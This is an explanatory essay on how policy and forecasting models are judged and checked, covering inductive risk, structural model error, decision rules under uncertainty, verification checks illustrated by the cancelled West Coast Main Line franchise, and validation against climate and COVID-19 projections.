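In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly require stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas later extended it to choices made earlier in research, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue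 sample in a study of a toxic chemical. A flood modeller makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to discard a suspiciously high river reading.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability of each outcome and let other people decide what to do. Winsberg's *Philosophy and Climate Science* calls this kind of reply the Bayesian response to arguments from inductive risk. Our town could follow Jeffrey's advice by having the engineer report the model's error rates and the council decide whether to use the model.

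Rudner had anticipated the reply, and objected that deciding a probability is 10% and not 15% also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Winsberg has also argued that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities climate models produce. Modellers have limited time, so they have to choose which processes to represent well, and they may prioritise the ones people care about most.

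Jeffrey's reply seems right about the final threshold, which modellers should leave to whoever is accountable for the decision. It works less well for the hundreds of choices inside a model, because no council could review them all. Modellers can at least list the choices most likely to affect the result and show how the result changes under the alternatives.

Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect this debate with adequacy for purpose. They argue that scientific assessment can accommodate values such as safety if it also assesses practical goals. On this approach, the river model's stated purpose can include the goal of avoiding missed floods, even if that causes false alarms. Reviewers can then test the model against this goal, and residents can object to the goal itself.

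### When the model's probabilities may be wrong

The town can learn its model's error rates by keeping a record of storms and warnings. A government choosing an energy strategy has no such record and often has to take its probabilities from the model itself. If the model has a structural error, those probabilities may be badly wrong.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, show how this can happen with an imaginary fish pond. An apprentice forecaster tries to predict the density of fish in the pond, *r*, as a fraction of the maximum the pond can hold. His model gives next week's density as:

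r′ = 4r(1 − r)

The true equation is slightly different:

r′ = (1 − ε) · 4r(1 − r) + ε · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1

After one week, the two equations never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues then took 1,024 starting densities, all consistent with the same observation, and ran them forward under each equation. The results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the apprentice was giving high probabilities to densities that would not occur. When they repeated the experiment from 2,048 different starting points, the apprentice's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

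The apprentice also opens a casino, where he sets the odds on the pond's density using his four-week forecasts, which had looked good. Nine gamblers who know nothing that he doesn't arrive with £1,000 each. Each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes within a certain range of probabilities. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have increased their money at least tenfold. Across 2,048 repetitions from different starting points, most casinos with £1 million in capital went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40 rounds.

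A forecaster who has the right equations but is unsure of the starting point can deal with that uncertainty by giving probabilities instead of a single prediction. This doesn't help if the equations are wrong. Frigg and colleagues object to averaging over several models as a remedy, because nobody can define the set of all possible models, and the ones people build may not include a correct one.

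They conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model, one in which effects aren't simply proportional to their causes, should have to show that small errors in its equations have only small effects. They tentatively suggest that forecasters offer less extreme odds than the model implies. For instance, the apprentice's casino survives when he treats every outcome as at least 20% likely. But the adjusted figures for an event and its opposite can add up to more than 100%, so they aren't probabilities, and the expected-value formula no longer applies to them.

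Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin have disputed the argument in several papers, including *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016). In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, they describe it as an argument by analogy from the pond to models such as climate models, and look for differences that limit the analogy. One difference that matters for policy is the kind of prediction. The apprentice wants to know the density in a particular week, whereas a climate modeller may only want to know whether the average temperature over 30 years will be higher if emissions rise. Frigg and colleagues accept that the problem depends on how detailed the predictions are, and that no rigorous proof extends their result from the pond to models in general.

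Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail, and that structural error limits a model's probability forecasts in principle if its dynamics are structurally unstable. A system is structurally unstable if *some* tiny change to its equations would substantially alter its behaviour. Structural instability doesn't imply that a particular model's errors have this effect, or that they have it within the period the decision covers.

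The pond example shows that a nearly correct model can give disastrous probabilities and that a forecaster may have no way of noticing, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. For policy, the burden of proof should probably depend on the model's track record. The town can check whether floods follow about half of its warnings, and rely on that figure without settling the dispute about equations. A government with no comparable record has more reason to want an argument that its model's errors stay small.

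In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith argue that decisions are more robust if people base them on their best estimate of real-world quantities than on the "optimal" figures from an imperfect simulation. If the engineer knows that the river model leaves out blocked drains, for example, the town should treat a flood as more likely than the model implies.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

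Several decision rules need less information about probabilities. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs none. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the option that would have been best, given what happened. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

The table applies it to the town, where barriers cost £20,000. The last two rows apply if the town knows the model's error rates but has no idea how common floods are, so they give the average regret over many storms of each kind.

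| Policy | Regret if there is a flood | Regret if there is no flood | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always put up barriers | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Never put up barriers | £80,000 | £0 | £80,000 |
| Follow the model (10% false alarms) | £16,000 | £2,000 | £16,000 |
| Follow the model (40% false alarms) | £16,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |

Without the model, the best choice under the rule is to put up the barriers, whereas under expected cost it was to do nothing. With the model, the best choice under the rule is to follow the warnings even at 40% false alarms, when following them was not the best choice under expected cost. So whether a model is good enough can depend on the decision rule as well as on the decision.

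The drawback of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities even when people know something about them. If only one storm in 1,000 caused a flood, always putting up the barriers would still rank above never doing so, although it would mean spending £20,000 per storm to prevent an average loss of £100. The ranking can also depend on options that would not be chosen under the rule. Suppose that the town could hold a riverside fair during the storm, which would earn £100,000 if there is no flood and lose £200,000 if there is. The fair has the highest worst-case regret, £180,000, so it would be rejected. But its potential earnings raise the worst-case regret of the barriers to £120,000 and that of doing nothing to £100,000. Doing nothing is now the best choice under the rule among the policies that don't use the model.

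*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, uses a model to look for weaknesses in a plan. Analysts run the model under many combinations of assumptions, identify those in which the plan does badly, and look for a change that would protect it. They repeat this until the plan does reasonably well across most of the futures they can imagine.

Suppose that the town doesn't know whether the chance of a flood is 2%, 5%, 15% or 30%, or whether the damage would be £50,000, £100,000 or £200,000. This gives 12 combinations. Doing nothing is fine in many of them, but at worst it costs £40,000 more per storm than the best option. Always using the barriers costs up to £19,000 more than the best option. The analysts might therefore consider sandbags, which cost £5,000 and prevent 70% of the damage. Sandbags are the cheapest option in only half of the combinations,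 but they never cost more than £4,300 above the best one.

Choosing a plan that protects against many possible futures means giving up the best result under the most likely assumptions. The choice depends on which futures the analysts include. A plan that does well in 10 of 12 combinations of assumptions doesn't necessarily have a 10 in 12 chance of success, because nobody has said how likely each combination is. If every run uses the same faulty equations, the plan may fail in a way that none of the runs shows, so analysts need to vary the model's structure as well as its inputs.

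The *confidence approach* keeps probabilities, but uses a wider range of them when more is at stake. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg) applies it to hurricane insurance, where companies often have several models that disagree. One leading modelling firm combines 13 models, some of which rest on incompatible theories of why hurricane activity fell in the 1970s and 1980s. The usual solution is an average that gives more weight to models that did better on past data. But an average conceals how much the models disagree, and the standard database contains only about 300 storms, too few to give reliable weights for rare events.

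In their simplified example, an insurer is selling a $100,000 policy against a hurricane hitting Fort Lauderdale. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%. The insurer proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the model that scored best, at 0.70%, and widens the range by adding the other models one at a time.
2. It groups these ranges into levels of confidence. A range that covers the best four models or fewer gives low confidence, one that covers five to eight gives medium confidence, and one that covers nine or ten gives high confidence.
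3. It rates the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1. This policy is its whole business, so it chooses 0.75.
4. It consults its own rule about caution, which requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9.
5. It takes the narrowest range at that level, 0.68% to 0.76%, and prices the policy for the worst case within it.

Holding enough capital to pay a claim costs the insurer $5,000, so its minimum price is $5,760. Using the models' weighted average probability would have given $5,720. Some real underwriters distrust that average and adjust it upwards, and doubling it would have given $6,440. If the stakes had required high confidence, the price would have been $5,910.

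The approach can change a decision as well as a price. Suppose the town considering flood barriers has a best estimate of 10% for the chance of a flood, with a medium-confidence range of 7% to 15% and a high-confidence range of 3% to 30%. At a cost of £20,000, the barriers are worthwhile if the chance is above 20%. A town that needs only medium confidence plans for 15% and does not put up the barriers, while one that needs high confidence plans for 30% and does.

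The user gives up a single answer that follows from the evidence alone. Two councils with the same models and the same stakes can make different choices because one is more cautious. Roussos and colleagues suggest that, for public policy, political debate could settle how much caution is appropriate. The ranges also depend on how people rank the models. For example, the eighth model was in the high-confidence group in step 2 until the modellers pointed out that it was built for a different region.

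The approach helps least when all the models might be wrong in the same way. Some climate scientists argue that the spread of results from existing models is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. If so, even the widest range deserves low confidence, and someone making a high-stakes decision would need a wider range than the models can support. In the extreme case, that range would be 0 to 100%, so the town would put up its barriers for every storm and the model would have no influence on the decision.

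## Checking the assumptions, the data and the code

A reviewer can find many of a model's faults before comparing any of its results with the real world. This is especially useful in policy, where the real outcome may not be known until years after the decision, if ever. The checks start with the ideas behind the model and end with the finished program.

### The conceptual model and the inputs

Reviewers begin with the conceptual model, the list of assumptions and relationships that programmers will turn into code. *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2000) recommends face validation, which means asking people who know the system whether the flowchart or equations are correct and reasonable for the model's purpose. For example, an installer reviewing the energy ministry's model of insulation grants might notice that it assumes every household that wants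 insulation gets it in the same year, although there are too few installers to do this.

Experts are good at spotting a missing cause like this one but find it harder to judge the size of an effect. Those from the same field may also share a mistaken belief. Sargent therefore wants modellers to test their assumptions on data as well. If the grant model treats each household's application as independent of the others, records from an earlier scheme could show whether neighbours tend to apply together.

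Next, the reviewer checks where each input came from, including who measured it, when and for what purpose, and what the team did to it afterwards. The ministry's figure for the energy saved per home might come from a trial in large detached houses, when most of the grants will go to flats. This check catches figures that are out of date, miscopied or borrowed from a different setting, but not errors in the original measurement. Sargent admits that modellers can do little to guarantee that data are correct, beyond collecting them carefully, testing them for internal consistency and investigating outliers.

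Inputs can also be wrong in combination even when each is accurate on its own. Balci warns that fitting a separate probability distribution to each input loses any correlation between them. If poorer households tend to live in colder homes, a model that draws income and heat loss separately will contain too few poor households in cold homes, and those may be the people the grant is for.

### The write-up, the code and the units

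The experts have reviewed the write-up, but the results come from the code, so someone has to check that the two match. Balci notes that programmers often change a model's logic without updating its documents. In the AI 2027 timeline model, a widely read forecast of AI progress, the write-up did not fully match the code.

The most thorough way to make the comparison is an inspection, which Balci describes as involving four to six people, including the designer, the programmer and a tester. They study the documents beforehand. At the meeting, one of them explains the design while the others check it for faults against a checklist, and the team records each fault without trying to fix it. The designer corrects the faults later, and the meeting's moderator confirms that the corrections haven't introduced new errors. An inspection takes much longer than an informal walkthrough, but Balci thinks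 it is worth the time because it finds faults early. It will still miss a mistake that appears in both the write-up and the code.

A unit check tests whether both sides of every equation have the same units. Multiplying the number of homes by kilowatt-hours saved per home and by pounds per kilowatt-hour gives pounds. If the programmer forgets the price, the result is in kilowatt-hours, and subtracting the cost of the grants from it makes no sense. The unit for money has to include the price year, because a pound bought more in 2010 than it does today.

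Units also let a reader judge whether an input is a sensible size. Balci's table of the gaps between cars in Blacksburg gives no unit. The average gap for lanes 1 and 2 together is about 4.5. If that is in seconds, nearly 800 cars arrive in an hour, which is believable at rush hour, but if it is in minutes, only 13 do, which is too few to explain the complaints to the town. A unit check can't detect a wrong number that has the right unit, or a wrong percentage, which has no unit.

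### Cases with a known answer

An extreme-value test can expose a wrong equation that looks fine with ordinary inputs. Suppose the ministry's model covers insulation, which reduces the heat a home needs, and new heating systems, which use less energy to supply each unit of heat. The programmer adds the two savings together:

energy use = E × (1 − a − b)

Here E is the home's original energy use, *a* is the share saved by insulation and *b* is the share saved by the heating system. But the second saving applies only to the heat the home still needs, so the equation should be:

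energy use = E × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

| Home using 20,000 kWh a year | Wrong equation | Right equation |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation saves 10%, new boiler saves 8% | 16,400 kWh | 16,560 kWh |
| Insulation saves 25%, heat pump saves 70% | 1,000 kWh | 4,500 kWh |
| Insulation saves 50%, heat pump saves 70% | −4,000 kWh | 3,000 kWh |

In the first row, the results differ by 1%, which no expert would notice. The result in the last row is impossible, because heating a house doesn't produce energy. Once the reviewer has found the fault there, they can see that the second row is also badly wrong, even though 1,000 kWh might have passed for a very efficient home. If the fault had gone unnoticed, the ministry would have overestimated the benefit of offering both grants to the same household.

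Setting one of the savings to zero would not have exposed the mistake, because the two equations then give the same result. Sargent's version of the test uses extreme *combinations* of inputs, including unlikely ones.

Degenerate cases are inputs that make the model so simple that the answer is obvious. In one of Sargent's examples, customers arrive faster than anyone can serve them, so the queue must keep growing. With a budget of zero, the grant model should show no grants but still some newly insulated homes, because some people would pay for the work themselves.

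A related test replaces random inputs with fixed ones so that the reviewer can work out the answer by hand. Suppose a car reaches the Blacksburg intersection every 10 seconds, the light is red for 30 seconds and then green for 30, and waiting cars leave the moment it turns green. The first three cars in each cycle wait 30, 20 and 10 seconds and the next three don't wait, so the average wait is 10 seconds. If the program gives 12, the difference needs an explanation.

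These tests are good at catching faulty equations and logic, but they often miss wrong values that look plausible. If someone types 18% instead of 8% for the boiler's saving, the model will still behave sensibly at every extreme.

Tracing means following one item through a run and redoing each step with a calculator. A reviewer of the grant model could follow a single household from its application to its heating bills two years later. The reviewer might find that the home starts saving energy in the month its owner applies, months before the installer arrives. But each trace covers only one path. Balci points out that a model can have millions of paths, too many to test, and that tests should be judged by how much of the range of possible inputs they cover. Tracing one typical household and a few unusual ones, such as a tenant or someone whose application fails, is therefore better than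 tracing 20 typical ones.

### Building the model twice

In an independent re-implementation, a second programmer rewrites the model from the write-up, without seeing the original code, and runs it on the same inputs. If the results differ, one of the programmers has made a mistake or the write-up is ambiguous. Ambiguities are worth finding because the first programmer may have made an important choice without reporting it. If the model includes random events, the programmers should compare averages over many runs, since two correct versions can differ on a single run.

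Re-implementation can't reveal a mistake in the write-up. Both programmers would follow a mistaken instruction to add the two energy savings, and their matching results would give the ministry false confidence. Re-implementing a large model also takes a lot of work. Sargent mentions a smaller version, reprogramming only the critical components and comparing the results. A government can also publish the code and let outsiders test it, though this may start a public dispute about which faults matter, as it did with the British epidemic model CovidSim.

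### The West Coast Main Line competition

In January 2012, the UK's Department for Transport invited companies to bid for the right to run trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. Bidders competed mainly on how much they would pay the government, so a company might promise too much, profit in the early years and then walk away. To guard against this, the department could require the bidder's parent company to commit a loan that would cover the operator's losses.

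The department had no method for calculating the size of this loan when it invited the bids, and no time to develop one. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department decided to use a model it had built for internal discussions of another policy, a scheme to compensate operators if the economy grew more slowly than forecast. The model ran a franchise through 500 scenarios for economic growth and counted how often the operator would default. Officials were supposed to increase the loan until the operator defaulted in no more than 4.4% of the scenarios. In practice they read the loan sizes off a one-page "ready reckoner" based on the model.

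The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) explains the error. Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the department's board, led the inquiry with help from outside lawyers and accountants. The model's inputs were in cash terms, so they included future inflation. The model converted them to 2010 prices and calculated the loan in those prices. Nobody converted the answer back, and officials read it as cash. Suppose an operator will be short of £100 million, in 2010 prices, in 2022. With inflation at 3% a year, it will need about £143 million in cash.

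For one bidder, First Group, the department calculated a loan of £252 million. Including inflation would have made it about £355 million, 41% more. Laidlaw says that the model's loan figures were too low by nearly 50%, and the exact factor depends heavily on when the losses would occur.

Several groups could have noticed the problem. The National Audit Office found that the department had no standard quality checks for models used in procurement, and made no extra checks when it gave this model a new purpose. Laidlaw heard that colleagues had reviewed the model, but found no record of what they did or of any audit. The analysts who built the model apparently believed it wasn't their job to check whether its outputs made sense.

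Senior managers took comfort from reviews that had looked at things other than the model. In November 2011, a panel of experts looked for weaknesses in the franchise plans, but there is no evidence that they considered the loan. In July 2012, the government's Major Projects Authority spent three days on the project and rated it green, but it had not designed its review to test the calculations. Managers steered the department's internal auditors towards a "lessons learned" exercise after the contract was signed. The bidders had the strongest motive to check the model, but the department refused to share it, partly for fear that they would challenge it.

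The department announced in August that First Group had won. Virgin, which had run the line since 1997, went to court. The accountancy firm PwC found the inflation error while helping the department to prepare its defence, and the government cancelled the competition on 3 October.

The table shows whether each check might have caught the error. The answers are inferences from the two reports, since nobody has rerun the checks.

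| Check | Would it have caught the missing inflation? |
|---|---|
| Expert review of the concept | Probably not, because working in constant prices is a sound method |
| Source of the inputs | No, because the inputs were correctly in cash terms |
| Write-up against code | Only if the write-up said which prices the loan was in |
| Units | Yes, if the reviewer treated 2010 pounds and cash as different units |
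| Extreme values | Yes, if someone tried very high inflation and saw that the loan didn't rise, but zero inflation would have hidden the error |
| Tracing | Yes, if someone followed one scenario as far as the cash the operator would owe that year |
| Re-implementation | Not if the second team also reported its answer in 2010 prices |

A unit check would have been by far the cheapest of these. It might have taken an afternoon.

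By December 2012, the department had spent or committed £8.9 million on staff and advisers, before refunding the bidders' costs. UK Parliament's *Reform of the rail franchising programme inquiry* puts the eventual cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more. Inflation was one reason for the cancellation, and another was that a committee of officials had treated the bidders unequally. The committee departed from the department's published method, cutting First Group's loan to £190 million and asking Virgin for £40 million when the calculations showed that it needed no loan. The Treasury then led a review of how departments check their most important models, and new government rules followed.

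### When to pay for an independent check

According to Balci, a model's developers are usually best able to devise good tests because they understand it best, but they are also biased because they may fear that a bad result will count against them. He recommends that the organisation set up a separate testing group that reports to top management. The developers can then explain the model to this group, which designs the tests.

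Hiring outsiders to check a model costs more than leaving the checks to the team that builds it. Sargent cites a 1986 account of independent evaluations of energy models, which concluded that a complete evaluation was extremely expensive and slow for what it achieved. He thinks a third party should be involved while the team is building the model, so that each stage has to pass its checks before the next begins. If the model is already finished, he would usually have the third party assess only the checks the team has already made.

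This is good advice if the team made those checks for the current use. The rail model was finished, but any earlier checks had been for a different purpose, so it needed new ones.

The department could have weighed the price of an independent check against the loss it might prevent, as the river town could with its validation study. Suppose a check of the rail model would have cost £250,000 and a failed competition costs £50 million. The check would have been worthwhile if it had at least a 1 in 200 chance of saving the competition. (Correcting the inflation error might not have saved this one, because the department also treated the bidders unequally.) A check is most worth paying for when the decision is expensive to reverse and someone is likely to challenge it, and less so when the government can try the policy on a small scale first and correct it cheaply.

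### Why sound parts can make an unsound model

Different people often build and test the submodels of a large model. Balci holds that the whole model may not be credible even if every submodel passes its tests, because the errors that testers allow in each part can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. Suppose the ministry multiplies the number of homes insulated by the energy saved per home and the price of energy, and accepts an error of 10% in each. If all three are 10% too high, the estimated benefit is 33% too high. Balci therefore recommends testing each submodel first, then the connections between them, and then the behaviour of the whole model.

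The parts may also rest on conflicting assumptions. The rail competition had a second fault of this kind, in how strongly passenger revenue was assumed to follow the economy. The department used an elasticity of 1.8 to adjust the bidders' revenue forecasts for risk, but the model that set the loans used 1.4. If GDP is 10% below forecast, revenue falls by about 17% with the first figure and 14% with the second. Laidlaw reports that using 1.8 in both would have raised some loans to two or three times what the department asked for. With the loans it did ask for, operators might have defaulted in about 30% of the scenarios, against a target of 4.4%.

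Officials knew that the figure for how closely revenue followed GDP was important. An internal paper from around January 2012 warned that if revenue followed GDP more closely than the model assumed, the loans would probably be too large for bidders to provide. The revenue adjustments used 1.8, from one version of the industry's forecasting handbook, and the loan model used 1.4, from a later version. Someone who reviewed only one of these calculations could have defended its figure. A reviewer would have had to follow a single bid through both to see the conflict.

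## Comparing the model with the real system

A model can pass every check on its assumptions, data and code and still give wrong answers, because the real system may not work as everyone believed. Testers therefore compare the model's output with measurements of the real system. How strongly a good match supports the model depends first on whether the modellers had already seen those measurements.

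### Data the model has not seen

If modellers have calibrated a model to past data, a close fit to the same data is weak evidence that the model is valid. Suppose an energy ministry's insulation scheme received 10,000, 12,000, 11,000, 13,000 and 12,000 applications in its first five years. A polynomial with five adjustable parameters can reproduce all five figures exactly, but its forecast for the sixth year is minus 10,000 applications.

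The usual remedy is to build the model on part of the data and test it on the rest, which Sargent (1984), in *A Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, calls historical data validation. If the ministry holds back a few years at random, the model can almost fill them in from the years on either side. Predicting the most recent years, or a region that the modellers left out, is a harder and more informative test. If the ministry wants to choose between grants of different sizes, the test data should also include a change in the size of the grant. Sargent recommends comparing the model with the system under at least two sets of conditions.

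Test data provide an independent check only the first time they are used. If the model fails and the team revises it and tests it again on the same data, those data have become part of the calibration. After enough attempts, a version may pass by luck, so a reviewer should ask how many versions the team tried.

Hindcasts have a similar weakness, since the modellers know what happened and may have tuned the model to it. The problem is worse when the history is short, as it is for models of AI progress. A reviewer also needs to know which inputs the modellers used. Running the grant model from 2019 to 2023 with actual gas prices tests how well it represents people's response to prices, while running it with the prices analysts expected in 2019 tests the forecast the ministry would have received.

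Forecasts made in advance avoid the problem of hindsight if the team records the model version, inputs and scoring method before the results arrive. The team also has to keep the forecasts that turn out badly. In public health, shared software now does much of this work. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes a standard system for collecting, combining and evaluating the output of many disease models.

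A ministry that needs a 20-year forecast can't wait 20 years to compare it with the outcome, but it can check the predicted number of insulation applications after three months. A large error would be a useful warning, but a small one would be only weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate in year 20, because by then the homes that are easiest to insulate will be finished and the remaining owners may behave differently.

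### Baselines and scores

An error is hard to judge on its own. Suppose the grant model predicts 52,000 applications and 50,000 arrive. An error of 4% sounds small, but if there were 51,000 applications the year before, someone who simply repeated that figure would have been only 2% out. A skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the baseline scores 0. The grant model scores −1. The baseline should be something the user could have relied on instead, because almost any model looks good compared with a poor one.

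Many models give a range instead of a single number, and testers often check *coverage*, the share of observations that fall inside the range. About 80% of observations should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. But a forecaster could also reach 80% by giving very wide intervals eight times out of ten and very narrow ones the other two.

A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to do this, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule is the interval score, where lower is better:

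S = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(0, l − o) + (2/α) · max(0, o − u)

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval, *o* is the observed value, and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to values outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is one point for each unit of width plus ten points for each unit by which the observed value falls outside the interval.

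Suppose one consultant gives an 80% interval of 50 to 70 seconds for the average wait, and another gives 58 to 62. If the wait turns out to be 61 seconds, both intervals contain it, so each consultant's score is the width of the interval, 20 for the first and 4 for the second. If the wait is 65 seconds, the first still scores 20, but the second scores 4 + 10 × 3 = 34, because the wait is 3 seconds outside the interval and each second adds 10 points.

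A forecaster does best by giving an honest range. Raising the upper end by one second certainly loses one point, but avoids losing about ten if the wait is longer than the new limit. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a longer wait is above 10%, so the best upper end is where the forecaster thinks that chance is exactly 10%. The same reasoning puts a 10% chance below the lower end, which leaves 80% in between.

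### Why zero difference is the wrong target

Suppose drivers in Blacksburg are known to wait exactly 60 seconds on average. The model's runs average 57 seconds, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The town has decided to tolerate an error of up to five seconds either way, because an error of that size wouldn't change its choice of timing.

A conventional significance test checks whether the data are compatible with a difference of zero. With 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6.0 to 0.0 seconds, so the model might be almost perfect or it might be outside the tolerance. With 300 runs, the interval narrows to about −3.9 to −2.1 seconds. The model now fails the conventional test because the interval excludes zero, but it is good enough because the whole interval is within the town's tolerance.

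The table adds a worse model, whose runs average 53 seconds.

| Model's mean wait | Runs | 95% interval for the difference | Test for zero difference | Test against a tolerance of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 seconds | 30 | −6.0 to 0.0 | Borderline | Undecided |
| 57 seconds | 300 | −3.9 to −2.1 | Fail | Pass |
| 53 seconds | 5 | −16.9 to 2.9 | Pass | Undecided |
| 53 seconds | 300 | −7.9 to −6.1 | Fail | Fail |

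The bad model passes the conventional test if the consultants run it only five times, while the good one fails if they run it 300 times. Sargent pointed out in 1984 that an inaccurate model is likely to pass when the sample is small, and an accurate one is likely to fail when it is large. A modeller who wants the model to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data. No simulation of an intersection will match the real wait exactly, so the conventional test shows only whether the sample was large enough to detect a difference already known to exist.

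The observed wait is uncertain too. If the 60 seconds is an average over 20 evenings, which also vary with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, the interval would still run from about −6.7 to 0.7 seconds after an unlimited number of model runs. To narrow it further, the town would have to send someone back to the roadside to observe more evenings, which takes more effort than running the model again.

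*An interval statistical procedure for use in validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2015) introduces a direct test of whether the difference between model and system lies within a stated range. *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2015) applies the test to a simple queue, where customers arrive every ten minutes on average and take an average of five minutes to serve. The model has the right averages, but its service times vary too little. Its users will accept an error of one minute in the average time a customer spends in the system.

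In the tests, the average is 11.7 minutes for the system and 10.0 for the model. The difference of 1.8 minutes is too large, so the model fails. The test revealed a real fault, because long services delay everyone behind them. A modeller who checked only the average service time would have missed this effect.

In this procedure, the model counts as valid until the data show otherwise, so a poor model can pass if there are few observations. To address this, Sargent and colleagues have the tester examine both the builder's and the user's risk before choosing the cut-off. In the queue example, they chose a cut-off that would reject a model exactly at the edge of the tolerance 60% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. A simpler option is to require the whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerance, as in the table. The model then passes only if the data show that it is accurate enough,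 which makes sense when accepting a bad model would do much more harm than rejecting a good one.

### Past climate projections

Climate modellers have been publishing forecasts for long enough that the early ones can be checked against measurements. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global average temperature with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. Fourteen of the projections come from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three come from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

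A projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues made a second comparison, based on warming per unit of *radiative forcing*. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. They calculated:

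implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The projected warming is divided by the projected change in forcing, then multiplied by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly how much the planet would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. If a modeller assumed too much greenhouse gas pollution but represented the climate correctly, the projected warming and change in forcing are both too large, but their ratio is still right.

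Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations when compared on temperature, and 14 were when compared on warming per unit of forcing. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, relative to a baseline that assumed no change in temperature. The table shows four of the projections.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
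| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC first report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

James Hansen's 1988 projection of global warming is well known because he presented it to the US Congress. Its middle scenario overestimated warming by about 54%, but forcing in that scenario also rose 27% faster than it actually did. Per unit of forcing, the scenario overestimated warming by roughly 20%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

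Several climate models of the 1970s, including Mitchell's, forecast temperature well because two errors roughly cancelled. The models assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in forcing, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and so exaggerates the warming. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. Judged on temperature alone, Mitchell's model would have ranked above Hansen's.

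The comparison that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone choosing between limits on emissions needs the model's response to forcing to be right. But a person deciding in 1988 how much warming to prepare for needed the projected temperature to be accurate, so errors in the assumed emissions would have mattered too.

Modellers may also blame every failure on their inputs. Hausfather and colleagues guard against this by applying the same calculation to every projection, using forcings its makers published or that could be worked out from their papers. The correction can lower a projection's score as well as raise it, as Mitchell's result shows.

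Their definition of "consistent" is weaker. A projection passes if the 95% interval for its difference from observations includes zero, which can happen because the data are too noisy to show that it is wrong. The projection in the IPCC's third report, from 2001, passes on warming per unit of forcing, but the range for its skill score runs from −0.13 to 0.98, so it may have been nearly perfect or worse than assuming no change. Testing whether the error fell within a set tolerance would have been more informative, although the acceptable error would depend on the use. The skill scores are better evidence and make a good case that even early models captured the main response of global temperature, but they don't test rainfall or regional climate.

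### Pandemic scenarios

Pandemic modellers see outcomes within months, but those outcomes depend on vaccines, new variants and people's behaviour. One solution is to forecast only a few weeks ahead. Another is to project what would happen under stated assumptions. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* advises people who use models in an outbreak to distinguish between the two. They need different tests. Sterman (1983) made the same argument about short-term prediction and long-term policy analysis in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*.

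The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub took the second approach. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it produced 16 rounds of projections and published 14 of them. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as how easily a variant spreads. The hub combined the teams' results into a single projection, called an ensemble.

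Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first compared the scenario assumptions with what happened. They found data on 19 of the uncertainties. For 14 of these, the true value fell between the two assumed values (for at least half of the period, if the value changed over time). The main problem was new variants. In half of the published rounds, a variant that nobody had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

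To test the models separately from the scenarios' assumptions, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened. This left about 31% of all scenario-week combinations, in which any large errors should come mainly from the models.

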